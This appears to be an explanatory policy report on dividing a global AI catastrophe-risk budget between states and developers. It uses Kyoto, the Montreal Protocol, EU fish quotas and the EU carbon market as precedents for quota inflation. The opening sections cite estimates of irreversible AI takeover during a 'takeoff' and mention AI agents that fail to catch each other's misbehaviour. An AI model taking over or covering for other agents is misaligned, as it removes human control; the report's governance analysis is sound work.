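# Dividing a global AI risk budget: states first, or developers directly?

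## What is a global AI risk budget, and how could it be divided?

A global AI risk budget is an agreed limit on the total probability of catastrophe, such as an irreversible loss of human control over AI, that AI development is allowed to impose on the world in a given period. The idea comes from pollution control, where governments cap the total amount of pollution and then divide the right to emit it. In AI, the risk comes from developers, the firms and other organisations that train frontier models (the most capable models of their time).

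The usual economic argument for a common limit is that developers and states have too little reason to limit risk on their own. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues point out in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that a company pays the full cost of its safety measures while the benefits go to everyone, so each company or country can wait for others to pay. A limit on total risk would require someone to decide who must reduce their share.

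Engineers already use the phrase "risk budget" in a narrower sense. *CENTRY* (2026), a framework for estimating the risk of a single AI system, adds up the maximum allowable risks from the system's datasets, hardware and models, and requires the system's overall risk to stay within that sum. A global budget applies the same arithmetic to all the world's developers.

### Size, recipients and enforcement

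Setting up a budget requires deciding how large the total is, who receives shares of it, and who enforces those shares. Keeping these decisions separate helps because a government could agree with one and reject the others.

The size of the budget depends heavily on what counts as a catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts and set the threshold at roughly a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses. The experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 percent chance of reaching that threshold between 2025 and 2030. Ten percent over five years is about 2 percent a year, so each of those 18 risks alone would be at least about twenty times a budget of 1 in 1,000 a year.

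The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a proposal for American regulation, uses a more severe definition, irreversible AI takeover, yet arrives at far larger numbers. Its worked example covers the "takeoff", the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that beats top human experts at virtually everything. At full speed, the takeoff lasts a year and a half and carries a 75 percent chance of takeover. Regulation reduces that to around 40 percent, or roughly 1 percent a month for each of three companies. Over a year, three companies at that rate would impose a risk of about 30 percent. The project calls the 1 percent threshold enormously high and compares it with the US aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. It bases the threshold on what the United States could achieve alone without losing its lead to China. A threshold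 based on what the public would accept would presumably be much lower.

Somebody also has to decide how large the budget should be. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) polled 166 experts, who generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set thresholds alone.

Shares of the budget can go to states or developers, and a different party can enforce the limits. A state could hold a share while foreign inspectors check its firms, or a global body could give shares directly to firms and rely on each firm's host state (the state with legal power over it) to punish violations. In the AI Futures Project's scheme, several third-party assessors with employee-level access to a company would each estimate its risk for a coming period, and the government would hold the company to a limit on the weighted average of their estimates.

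### A budget of 1 in 1,000, and how the risks add up

Suppose governments agree on a global AI risk budget that allows a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe each year. Because the budget renews every year, the risk accumulates to about 1 percent over a decade and 9.5 percent over a century. The governments split the annual budget into 1,000 units of one in a million each. An allowance is the right to impose one unit of risk, and a quota is the number of allowances that a state or firm receives.

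There are three states and six firms. State A has 500 allowances and gives 250 to firm A1, 150 to A2 and 100 to A3. State B has 400 and gives 250 to B1 and 150 to B2. State C has 100 and only one firm, C1. The numbers are invented, and the comparison of the two routes doesn't depend on 1 in 1,000 being the right total.

To check that six firms using their full quotas stay within the budget, write pᵢ for the probability that firm i causes a catastrophe during the year. The firm gets through the year without one with probability 1 − pᵢ. If the firms' risks are independent, the chance that all of them get through is the product of those terms, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is

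P = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

For two firms, this works out to p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂. Subtracting the last term avoids double counting years in which both fail, and the term is tiny when the risks are small. For firms with 250 and 150 units, the combined risk is about 0.04 of a unit less than 400. For all six firms, the correction is about 0.4 of a unit, so the exact total is about 0.0009996, compared with a simple sum of 0.001. When risks are this small, a regulator can add up the allowances.

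Adding probabilities overstates the total when the risks are large. If three companies each pose a 1 percent risk a month for 18 months, the risks sum to 54 percent, but compounding them gives about 42 percent. A budget that large is easier to keep in hazard rates, as *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) does. The hazard rate is the monthly risk of catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Hazards add exactly, and a cumulative hazard H converts to a probability of 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year adds up to 0.12, or a probability of about 11 percent.

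### Why the risks are not independent

The formula assumes that firms fail independently of one another, but there are good reasons to doubt this.

Developers use similar methods and data, and their models make similar mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers pick the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict, so a count of providers can overstate how diverse a group of models is. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports, across three datasets, that more accurate models also make similar mistakes. Wrong answers in tests are only indirect evidence about catastrophes, but it is hard to see why dangerous flaws would be less widely shared than harmless ones.

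Correlation between firms' failures cannot by itself push the combined risk over the budget, because the chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their separate chances, however the events are linked. In the example, if the other five firms failed only in years when A1 also failed, the combined risk would drop to 250 units.

Adding up firms' risk estimates can understate the total risk. An assessor who misses a flaw in one firm's model will probably miss it in the others, so the errors do not cancel out. If a common flaw doubled every firm's true risk, the actual total would be about 2,000 units when the estimated total was 1,000. A budget that counts each firm's risk separately also omits failures that cannot be attributed to a single firm, such as when similar AI agents pass errors to one another or fail to catch each other's misbehaviour.

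Racing is the other difficulty, because a firm's own risk depends on how fast its rivals move. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models laboratories that compete for a commercial prize, where each bears only part of the danger that its own speed adds. In the model, three racing laboratories get through the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with a chance of about 4 percent. If one laboratory slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and adding laboratories makes each of them race harder. The inputs are illustrative, and several come from the AI Futures Project's guesses, so the sizes of these effects deserve little trust. The mechanism is more believable, and it implies that B1's 250 units may be a fair estimate of its risk only until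 A1 speeds up.

Quotas that actually bound all six firms would act as a common rule and stop this. The firms would then compete over the quotas and the risk estimates counted against them, so it matters who hands the quotas out.

### The two routes

Under two-level allocation, a global body divides the budget among the states, and each state divides its share among its own firms. In the example, the global body sets the three national shares (500, 400 and 100), and the governments set the quotas for the six firms. Under direct allocation, the global body sets the six firms' quotas itself, and there are no national shares.

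If everyone follows the rules, both routes can give each firm the same allowance. They differ in who can change that allowance afterwards. Under two-level allocation, State A is free to raise A1's allowance from 250 to 300 by taking 50 from A2 and A3, which leaves global risk unchanged. But it could also raise A1's allowance to 300 without reducing any other firm's. This is quota inflation, in which a state issues more allowances than the common target permits or understates the risk charged against them.

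Now let each state issue 10 percent too much.

| Firm | Host state | Quota within the budget | Quota if each state issues 10% more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | A | 250 | 275 |
| A2 | A | 150 | 165 |
| A3 | A | 100 | 110 |
| B1 | B | 250 | 275 |
| B2 | B | 150 | 165 |
| C1 | C | 100 | 110 |
| Simple sum | | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Exact combined risk | | 999.6 | 1,099.5 |

The world's risk rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 910, though none of the three states has done anything dramatic. State C added ten units and could truthfully say that the budget would have failed without the addition. State A's firms received 50 extra allowances, and the risk those allowances permit falls on people in every country, most of whom get none of the profit.

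States can produce the same result without issuing extra allowances. If the regulators in all three states record every 110 units of actual risk as 100, the published quotas still add up to 1,000 and every firm appears to comply, but the true total is again about 1,100. This is harder to detect than issuing extra allowances, because no figure in any national plan is too high.

Direct allocation prevents states from over-issuing, since they issue nothing. The global body could still set the total too high or give in to lobbying. Direct allocation may also do little to stop risk from being understated if assessors depend on the host state for access to a firm's offices and data centres. A state that wanted to help its firm could delay that access or supply evidence that favours it.

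### Caps, trading and uniform ceilings

Most experience with dividing a total comes from cap-and-trade schemes for pollution. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph) uses the EU carbon market, launched in 2005, as its model. Regulators cap total emissions, distribute permits, and let polluters trade them, so firms that can cut emissions cheaply sell their spare permits to firms that can't.

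In the running example, C1 might cut its risk from 100 units to 60 through better security and slower testing. It could then sell 40 allowances to B2, which may now impose 190 units instead of 150. The total stays at 1,000, and the reduction happens where it costs least. This only works if a unit represents the same amount of risk everywhere. If C's assessors are lax and C1's true risk is still 100, the sale adds 40 units to the world's risk.

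Trading also makes inflation more harmful, because a firm given an allowance it doesn't need can sell it to somebody who will probably use it. Without trading, the allowance would go unused.

A cap is binding when the parties dividing it cannot raise it and it is lower than what they would otherwise use. If the six firms would have imposed only 900 units without the scheme, a cap of 1,000 changes nothing. Over-allocation means giving recipients more allowances than they would have used without a cap. It is easy to confuse with quota inflation, but either can happen without the other. If State C issued exactly its 100 allowances and C1 would have used only 80 without a cap, State C would have over-allocated without inflating its quota. If State A inflated its quota to 550, its firms would still have to make cuts if they would otherwise have used 700.

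A regulator can measure a power plant's carbon emissions after the year has ended and fine the owner for any excess over its allowances. But the AI Futures Project notes that checking afterwards is no use when a single failure is irreversible, so risk has to be assessed in advance. An AI firm's allowances would therefore have to cover either an estimate of its risk before it acts or a proxy such as training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model).

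A quota is also different from a uniform ceiling, which puts the same limit on every training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with such a ceiling, banning any run above 10^24 operations. A uniform ceiling does not limit the number of runs. If each run at the ceiling carried 50 units of risk, twenty runs would use up the example budget and forty would use twice as much. A quota limits the holder's total risk but not how the holder divides it among runs, so A1 could use its 250 units on five such runs or on one much riskier run. An advantage of the uniform ceiling is that a government has no national share to pad, although it can still fail to enforce the limit.

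The AI Futures Project's limit of 1 percent a month is also a uniform ceiling, applied to each company. If three companies became six, the total permitted risk would roughly double unless the regulator lowered the limit.

### How things stand in December 2026

No government or treaty body appears to have adopted a global AI risk budget, whether divided among states first or directly among developers. Chatham House (2026) judged in March that the political economy of AI makes binding, enforceable coordination close to impossible on many aspects of governance. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which argues that the world lacks tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development and asks the US government to support an international effort to build them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that the leading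 developers' safety frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and genuinely independent audits, so companies' own rules are not a substitute for a global budget.

Several proposals come near to a budget:

- The AI Futures Project's cap on each company's monthly risk is the closest in its unit, since it limits catastrophe directly, but it is a domestic American scheme.
- Christoph proposes an aggregate cap on compute for high-stakes training runs, with tradable permits weighted by risk, and so divides a total among developers, though in units of compute.
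- Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have companies move computing power out of capabilities research, with a 15 percent cap in their main example.
- Scher and colleagues would hold every country to the same training limits under a coalition led by the United States and China.
- OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.
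- *AI 2040: Plan A*, a US–China plan from the AI Futures Project, would make computing power visible to both governments, but a critic objects in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that it has almost nothing on how governments would decide which uses to permit.

Official policy is further from a global risk budget. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the White House accord of September 2026 as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord sets no penalties, and Gan observes in the racing paper that it leaves each company free to develop as fast as it likes.

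## What happened when other limits were divided among states first?

Nobody has divided AI risk among states yet, so the evidence on two-level allocation has to come from other fields. The closest cases are the Kyoto Protocol's limits on greenhouse gases, the Montreal Protocol's limits on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the European Union's catch limits for fish. In each, states hold the shares and decide who at home may use them. The results vary widely. Kyoto left its members with far more allowances than they needed, and EU ministers have usually set catches above scientific advice. The United States divided its ozone limits among a few companies with little room for excess.

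### How Kyoto's assigned amounts worked

Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 to limit the emissions of 38 industrialised and formerly communist states. Each state's limit, its assigned amount, covers the five years from 2008 to 2012. The calculation has three steps:

1. Take the state's emissions in a base year, which for most states is 1990.
2. Multiply by the percentage beside the state's name in Annex B, the treaty's list of national targets.
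3. Multiply by five, for the five years of the period.

The UN climate secretariat, the UNFCCC, keeps the accounts. Its *Annual compilation and accounting report for Annex B Parties* (2011) lists Australia's base-year emissions as 547.7 million tonnes (of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other gases) and its average annual limit as 108% of that level. Its five-year assigned amount was therefore 547.7 × 1.08 × 5, or about 2,958 million tonnes. Australia received one allowance for each of those tonnes and had to hand one in for every tonne it emitted. Only the five-year total counted, so a state could offset high emissions in one year with lower emissions in another.

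Under Article 17, states could trade these allowances with one another, much as firms do in a cap-and-trade scheme. The rules also required each state to hold a reserve, so that it wouldn't sell allowances it would later need. Australia's reserve was 90 percent of its assigned amount.

The treaty gave assigned amounts only to states, not to companies. A government could tax its firms, regulate them, give them permits, or leave them alone and buy allowances abroad. Practice varied widely. According to the UNFCCC accounts, at the end of 2010 the Australian government still held all of the country's allowances, while companies in Austria held 47 million of the 355 million in the national registry.

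### Europe's joint target

Article 4 of the treaty let a group of states combine their targets and divide the total again among themselves. The fifteen states then in the EU took a joint target of 92 percent of base-year emissions and split it under the burden-sharing agreement. Germany accepted a limit of 79 percent. France and Finland could stay at 100 percent, and Spain, Greece and Portugal could increase their emissions by 15, 25 and 27 percent. The European Commission's (2001) proposal to make these levels law left each member to choose how to meet its own.

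The table compares five members' assigned amounts with what they would have received under a uniform 92 percent, in millions of tonnes over the five years.

| Member | Agreed percentage | Assigned amount | Amount at a uniform 92% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 79 | 4,868 | 5,669 | −801 |
| Austria | 87 | 344 | 364 | −20 |
| Belgium | 92.5 | 674 | 670 | +4 |
| Finland | 100 | 355 | 327 | +28 |
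| France | 100 | 2,820 | 2,594 | +226 |

Germany accepted an emissions limit about 800 million tonnes lower than it would have had under an equal cut. The members had settled the joint total before dividing it, so any growth in Portugal's emissions had to be matched by a cut elsewhere. Morel and Shishlov (2014), in *Ex-post evaluation of the Kyoto Protocol*, report that the fifteen national amounts came to 19 million tonnes less than the joint total of 19.6 billion. The bargaining within Europe therefore did not increase the total Europe could emit.

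Pooling took some pressure off individual members. If the fifteen members together held enough allowances, each of them counted as compliant. Italy and Luxembourg were short of allowances at the end of 2013, and the members had no agreed rule on who would supply the missing ones.

### How states gained slack in the negotiations

The treaty as a whole aimed to cut emissions by at least 5 percent, but states set their national percentages by bargaining, and no state had to accept a smaller allowance because another had obtained a larger one.

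Russia and Ukraine obtained the most. Both had a target of 100 percent of their emissions in 1990, just before the Soviet economy collapsed. By 1997 their emissions had dropped so far that this target allowed them to emit more than they already did. Allowances that a state can spare because its emissions fell before the treaty, for unrelated reasons, are usually called hot air. Morel and Shishlov put the hot air across all the formerly communist states at 2.22 billion tonnes a year, the drop in their emissions between the base year and 1997. The 36 states that took part to the end had an official combined target of a 4 percent cut, which would have been 22.5 percent without the hot air.

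Russia and Ukraine had the two largest surpluses. Russia had an assigned amount of 16.6 billion tonnes and emitted 11.2 billion, leaving a surplus of 5.4 billion (UNFCCC, *Final compilation and accounting report for the Russian Federation*, 2016). Ukraine had an assigned amount of 4.6 billion tonnes and emitted 2.0 billion, so it could have more than doubled its emissions and still complied (UNFCCC, *Final compilation and accounting report for Ukraine*, 2017). Together, the two surpluses equal about 40 percent of the assigned amount of the fifteen EU states.

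Negotiators in 1997 knew about the hot air and expected the United States to buy much of it. They could also reasonably have expected Russia to use up part of its surplus as its economy recovered, but emissions in the region rose only a little. The hot air came from over-allocation, not quota inflation, because Russia issued exactly the quota the treaty gave it.

Some states secured targets above 100 percent of base-year emissions: 101 for Norway, 108 for Australia and 110 for Iceland. Such a target can still require effort if emissions would otherwise have grown faster, but Australia's required less than it appears to. Article 3.7, which campaigners called the Australia clause, let a state whose land use was a net source of emissions in 1990 add land-use emissions to its base. Australia was clearing a lot of forest at the time, so the clause raised its base by 31.6 percent, from about 416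 million tonnes to 548 million. This gave it roughly 710 million extra allowances over five years. Clearing then slowed, and by 2008 it added only about 33 million tonnes a year, net of new planting. Australia's other emissions that year were about a third above their 1990 level, yet the country was still within its average yearly allowance.

The concession to Iceland was narrower. In 2001, four years after the targets were set, governments agreed that a small state could leave a large new industrial project out of its total if the project would push it over its limit. Iceland left out emissions from four plants, about 14 percent of its total, and would otherwise have had to buy allowances. The amount was trivial for the climate, but a similar exemption for AI might not be trivial, since a small state's entire industry may be one large project. State C in the running example, with its single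 developer, could ask for the same exemption.

The rules for counting forests also came after the targets. They moved Australia, Italy, New Zealand and Slovenia from missing their targets to meeting them. A state that had failed to get an easier target could therefore push for easier accounting rules. A risk budget would be more vulnerable to this, because the method for estimating an AI developer's risk is far less settled than the method for counting tonnes of greenhouse gas.

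States could also bargain by threatening to stay out. The Kyoto Protocol needed ratification by states with at least 55 percent of the industrialised group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions, and after the United States pulled out, it could not reach that share without Russia. Russia ratified in 2004, arguably in return for EU support for its bid to join the World Trade Organization. Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6 percent below their 1990 level, but in 2009 they were 17 percent above it. It withdrew in 2011, and its environment minister cited the penalties it would otherwise face.

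### What became of the surplus

Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*, calculate from the final data that the 36 remaining states emitted an average of 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than their combined target allowed. They attribute 2.2 billion of this to hot air. Only nine states emitted more than their targets allowed, and all nine used bought allowances and credits to comply.

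The cap barely constrained its members, and hot air only partly explains why. On Morel and Shishlov's figures, if governments had cancelled the hot air, the same 36 states would have missed their target by only 32 million tonnes a year, and the forest rules would have more than covered that. The financial crisis also helped them meet the target by cutting emissions across the developed world. Hot air would have mattered much more if the United States and Canada had stayed in. Cancelling it would then have left a gap of about 1.2 billion tonnes a year, which members would have had to close with real cuts.

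Without its main buyer, most of the surplus never sold. Eastern European states exported about 800 million allowances and 630 million project credits, together roughly an eighth of the five-year surplus, and earned a few billion euros. Companies traded many of those allowances with each other in the EU's carbon market. Estonia sold 72.6 million allowances to Austria, Spain, Luxembourg and Japanese companies for 388 million euros, or a little over 5 euros each. The price of project credits later fell below 50 US cents a tonne, as European demand for them was met.

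Under the Joint Implementation scheme, an investor could pay for an emission cut in another state and receive credits deducted from that state's assigned amount. The size of the cut depended on a baseline, an estimate of what the plant would have emitted without the project. Ukraine, which was in no danger of missing its target, credited nitric acid plants against the most lenient baseline available. France had few allowances to spare and used much stricter baselines for the same kind of project. A government with a surplus loses little when its firms exaggerate their cuts. A state whose AI quota exceeded its developers' needs would have just as little reason to question risk estimates that favored them.

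Ukraine's own accounts were poor too. A 2010 review found its emissions inventory incomplete and opaque, and Ukraine lost the right to transfer credits abroad from late 2011 until 2012. In 2015 it missed the deadline for handing in its allowances, although Carbon Pulse's *Ukraine in non-compliance with Kyoto Protocol* reports that it held about twice as many as it needed.

Governments dealt with the leftover allowances at Doha in 2012, when they wrote the rules for a second period from 2013 to 2020. A state could carry its surplus over, but could use it only for emissions above its new target, and trade in old allowances was tightly limited. A state's new allowances could not exceed its average emissions in 2008–2010. Ukraine ended the first period with about 2 billion allowances to carry over. Morel and Shishlov estimate that, under Ukraine's pledge at the time, its emissions would have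 had to be 79 percent above their recent level before it could use any of them. Russia took no target for the second period, so it could not use its leftover allowances then.

The Doha rules neutralised most of the Kyoto Protocol's surplus emission allowances, known as "hot air", fifteen years after negotiators had created them. A similar repair to an AI budget might come too late to prevent a catastrophe. Unused AI allowances could expire each year so that no surplus builds up.

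### Ozone: a national limit and a handful of companies

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 also limits each state's production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals to a shrinking percentage of a past level. Governments then have to keep their own producers within those limits.

In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency divided the national limit among companies by giving each one allowances and cutting them on a schedule. Its 1992 rule based each company's allowances on how much it had produced or imported in a baseline year. Companies use up allowances when they make or import the chemicals. The purpose, according to the Federal Register (1995), is to keep the country within its treaty obligations. Companies can trade allowances, but the seller loses slightly more than it transfers, so every sale lowers the total.

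The eCFR's *Apportionment of baseline production allowances for class I controlled substances*, part of the US government's online code of regulations, lists only four producers of the main group of CFCs (the chemicals once common in refrigerators and aerosol cans). Adding up each company's entries gives DuPont 165.6 million kilograms, Allied-Signal 82.1 million, Elf Atochem 52.9 million and Laroche 28.2 million. DuPont had half of the 328.8 million total. For another chemical, methyl chloroform, the list is exact enough to include DuPont's two kilograms alongside Dow's 168 million.

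If the schedule allowed half of the baseline in some year, DuPont's 165.6 million would become 82.8 million and the other three companies' allowances would shrink in proportion. The government had little room to favour one of them. The CFC baseline year was 1986, before the treaty existed, so no company could raise its baseline by producing more once it knew the rules. The national baseline was in effect the sum of the companies' own past output, so there was no separate national figure to inflate. Because the schedule led to a phase-out, an extra allowance would soon have become worthless.

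This is the most encouraging precedent for two-level allocation, and it involved about as many companies as there are frontier AI developers. But it depended on companies having already measured the quantity being limited, in some cases to the kilogram. No developer has a comparable record of the risk it imposed in a past year. Basing quotas on past output also rewards the companies that polluted most. A similar baseline for AI would give the largest quotas to the developers that had taken the largest risks, and nothing to a firm that started later.

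### Fish: fixed shares of a catch that ministers can raise

EU fisheries have the opposite arrangement to Kyoto's. The states' shares hardly change, but the total can change every year. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), a scientific body, advises how much of each fish stock boats can safely catch. The European Commission then proposes a limit, and the member states' fisheries ministers set it. Each state receives a fixed percentage based on its historical catches. A minister who wants more fish for the national fleet has to get the total raised or swap quota with another state.

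Ministers have mostly set catch limits above the scientific advice. In *Landing the blame*, Carpenter, Kleinjans and colleagues (2016) compared about 1,500 limits from 2001 to 2015 with the ICES advice. The limits exceeded the advice by 20 percent on average, or about 471,000 tonnes of fish a year. These figures count limits below the advice as zero excess, so they do not offset the limits above it. The excess shrank from 33 percent in 2001 to 7 percent in 2015, but the share of limits above the advice stayed at about seven in ten.

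The excess was largest for Spain and Portugal, which faced the deepest recommended cuts and got limits 37 percent above the advice. Finland's limits were 10 percent above the advice, which would on average have let its catches grow. Ministers negotiate behind closed doors, so the public can see which countries benefited but not which ones asked for higher limits. John Gummer, a former British fisheries minister, said that the arguments are "not about conservation, unless of course you are arguing about another country".

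Measuring the excess against ICES advice may understate the problem. Rainer Froese and colleagues argued in the journal Science that the advice for northern European seas is itself too high, because it repeatedly relies on predicted recoveries that never happen. GEOMAR's *Why Europe’s Fisheries Management Needs a Rethink* (2025) summarizes a pattern the team calls the overfishing ratchet, in which the Commission often proposes more than the scientists advise, and ministers approve the proposal or go higher. Some limits ended up higher than the amount fishers could catch, so they did not restrict fishing. Froese's team wants an independent institution, with the autonomy of a central bank, to set ceilings that ministers cannot exceed. The Thünen Institute, Germany's federal fisheries research institute, has questioned the proposal and notes that the team selected its examples.

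Recent results are mixed. For 2026, ministers set 81 percent of the Atlantic limits that the EU manages alone at levels meant to be sustainable, according to the European Commission's *EU Fisheries Ministers Agree on Fishing Opportunities for 2026*. In the north-east Atlantic, the share of stocks being overfished has fallen from about two thirds in 2003 to 31 percent. But ministers also dropped a plan to cut trawling days in the Mediterranean. Spain, which had opposed the plan, kept 143 days, according to Business Recorder's *EU countries strike deal on 2026 fishing quotas, avoid tighter Mediterranean curbs*.

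Stocks that the EU shares with other states fare worse. Where non-EU states held more than a third of a stock, Carpenter and colleagues found that catch limits exceeded scientific advice by an average of 24 percent. In *Unsustainable EU and UK fishing limits* (2025), ClientEarth objected that the 2026 limits for several depleted shared stocks were again above the advice. Britain now negotiates separately, and government scientists judged 31 of its 79 catch limits to be in line with the advice, down from 35 a year earlier, according to figures published by Newswav.

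States have not agreed on a total catch limit for mackerel. Most members of the regional fisheries commission rejected a limit in line with scientific advice, according to the European Commission's *North-East Atlantic fisheries sway over serious disagreements on sustainable fishing* (2025), though this is one party's account. The EU then set its own provisional quota for the first half of 2026.

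### Three places where inflation can enter

A two-level scheme has three figures that someone can push up: the total, a state's share, and the quotas the state gives its firms.

Fisheries ministers push up the total catch limit. Suppose the three states in the running example have fixed shares of 50, 40 and 10 percent, and their ministers meet each year to set the budget. If they raise it from 1,000 units to 1,200, State A gets 600, State B gets 480 and State C gets 120. Every state gets more without cheating, so only people outside the meeting have a reason to object. An AI budget would be easier to raise than a catch limit, because ministers could choose among widely differing expert estimates of catastrophic risk, while a fisheries minister has to justify exceeding a single official figure.

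The slack in Kyoto's budget came from the states' shares. Suppose State C demands 300 units instead of 100 as a condition of joining, and neither State A nor State B gives any up. The budget is again 1,200. C1 still imposes only 100 units, so the extra 200 do no harm until State C sells them to State A, whose firms may then impose 700. Kyoto's "hot air" worked the same way. If the three states had first fixed the budget at 1,000, as the EU did with its joint target, State C's extra 200 would have had to come from A and B.

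Fixing the total before dividing it is an easy safeguard, but states that dislike their shares will then have a reason to challenge the total, so a treaty has to protect both the total and the shares. The Montreal Protocol did so by tying them to output that companies had already recorded, but no such record exists for AI.

The remaining opening is the division among firms, which differs legally from the other two. A state that wins a higher total or a larger share changes the common target, so all its allowances are legitimate, whereas a state that inflates its firms' quotas violates the target.

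Kyoto offered some protection against overly generous quotas. A government that gave its steelworks too much had to cut emissions from cars or homes instead, or buy allowances abroad. Under an AI risk budget, a state would have no other sector to cut, since all of its risk comes from its developers, and any extra quota would add directly to the world total.

The EU's carbon market provides the fullest record of how governments treat their own firms. From 2005, each member state wrote a national allocation plan for its industries.

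## How much did European governments over-allocate to their industries?

In 2005, the first year of the EU's carbon market, governments handed out about 4 percent more allowances than firms used. Part of that surplus was over-allocation and part came from firms cutting their emissions, but the accounts don't separate the two. The main estimates put over-allocation at roughly 100 million allowances a year, or 5 percent of the total, mostly in about half of the member states. Western governments gave manufacturers easier terms than power companies. In eastern Europe almost all firms, including power companies, received too much, so the wish to protect exporters explains less of the over-allocation there.

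### How a government wrote its plan

The market covers about 10,800 installations, mostly power and heating plants, along with refineries and factories that make steel, cement, glass, ceramics and paper. They emit about 40 percent of the EU's greenhouse gases. The European Union's *Directive 2003/87/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2003) required each government to write a plan for 2005 to 2007, stating how many allowances it would issue and how it would divide them. The plans were due by 31 March 2004, less than six months after the EU adopted the directive.

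An annex to the directive listed eleven criteria for the plans. The total had to be consistent with the state's Kyoto target and no more than was "likely to be needed" to apply the criteria strictly, which is close to circular. Another criterion forbade governments to favour particular firms or activities unduly, while the last let them take account of competition from outside the EU. None of the criteria contained a formula, so each government had to forecast what its industries would emit and defend the forecast. The directive's article on the method of allocation required governments to give away at least 95 percent of the allowances. Denmark chose to auction the remaining 5 percent, three other states planned smaller auctions, and the rest planned none.

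*The Allocation of European Union Allowances* (Buchner, Carraro and Ellerman, 2006) drew lessons from ten of these plans. The biggest problem was that hardly any government knew how much each factory emitted. Only Denmark, which already ran its own carbon trading scheme, had good records. National inventories relied on energy statistics for the whole economy. Where officials had older figures for individual installations, these could differ by as much as 20 percent from what the firms now submitted. Most governments also lacked the legal power to demand the data, so they asked firms to volunteer it. A firm that sent nothing would get no allowances, and a firm that reported high emissions could expect more.

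Germany wanted to base allowances on emissions in 1990, the Kyoto base year, but nobody could reconstruct that year's emissions for each factory. Most governments used an average of a few recent years instead, and several added exceptions that helped individual firms. British firms could leave out their lowest year. In Spain, Denmark and the Czech Republic, a firm could use its latest emissions if they were higher than its average. Hungary negotiated a baseline separately with each large emitter.

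Where a government had already fixed the total, a higher baseline for one firm meant fewer allowances for the others. Ellerman and Buchner (2006) note in *Over-Allocation or Abatement?* that this gave firms a reason to challenge competitors' inflated claims, and that officials also checked the figures against other information. An AI regulator would also depend on figures from the firms receiving quotas, but rival developers probably know less about each other's risks than cement makers know about each other's kilns.

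The environment ministry usually led the allocation. The economy or trade ministry joined in, sometimes to help obtain data and sometimes because industry wanted it there, and a few disputes between the two reached the head of government. Most governments split the national total among sectors, then split each sector's share among its installations. Trade associations bargained for their sectors, and groups of firms argued that their own products would grow faster than the rest. Britain started with 14 sectors and ended with 52. Environmental groups mostly stayed out of the division among firms.

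Bargaining of this kind can produce a surplus even if nobody lies. István Bart, who contributed to the study of the ten plans, pointed out that a reasonable forecast for a sector is always lower than the total that would make each of its firms feel safe. Every firm wants a margin in case it has a good year, but they won't all have one at once. A government that gives each firm its margin will therefore over-allocate to the sector.

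Ireland involved industry less directly. It was still investigating an earlier scandal over similar grants, so the government delegated allocation to the independent agency that issued environmental permits. The agency did the technical work with consultants and some advisory groups that included industry, and the government set the total and the main principles on the agency's recommendation. Irish installations ended 2005 about 16 percent short of allowances. This is consistent with an independent agency resisting pressure better than a ministry does, but a single case is weak evidence, especially since the government kept control of the total and Ireland had a demanding Kyoto target. British installations had an even larger shortfall, although their government had bargained with industry in the usual way.

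### The surplus of 2005 and the price collapse

In May 2006, the European Commission published the first year's emissions for each installation. Ellerman and Buchner added them up for 23 member states. Governments had given the installations 2,087.9 million allowances for 2005, and the installations had emitted 2,006.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The surplus was 81.3 million allowances, or 3.9 percent of the allocation.

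Allocations relative to emissions varied widely between states. Lithuania's installations had 51 percent of their allowances left over after covering their emissions, while those in Poland and France each had about 13 percent. British installations emitted 18 percent more than their allocation, a shortfall of 36 million allowances, and accounted for about 60 percent of the net demand for allowances from other states.

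These totals leave out the allowances that governments held back for new factories, auctions and other purposes. Spread evenly over the three years, these reserves would add about 85 million allowances a year and raise the surplus to about 8 percent. The surplus of allowances already handed out shrank a little in the second year. *Over-allocation or abatement?* (Ellerman and Buchner, 2008) puts that surplus at about 3 percent for 2005 and 2006 together.

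On Monday 24 April 2006, the price of an allowance closed at €29.20. The next day the Netherlands and the Czech Republic announced that their installations had emitted 7 and 15 percent less than their allocations. France and the Walloon region of Belgium then also reported surpluses, and Spain reported a smaller shortage than traders had expected. By the close on Friday the price was €13.35, a fall of 54 percent in four days. Traders had known the total number of allowances since mid-2005, so it was the low emissions that surprised them.

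The price stayed near €15 until late September and then fell again. *The EU Emissions Trading Scheme in numbers* (Graichen and Graichen, 2007) reports that after the warm winter of 2006–07 it became generally accepted that the market would continue to have a surplus of allowances, and the price dropped below €1 in the spring. Firms could not carry spare allowances beyond the trading period, which ended in 2007, so any surplus left at that point was nearly worthless. Allowances for 2008 continued to trade at between €12 and €25.

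### Telling over-allocation from a long position

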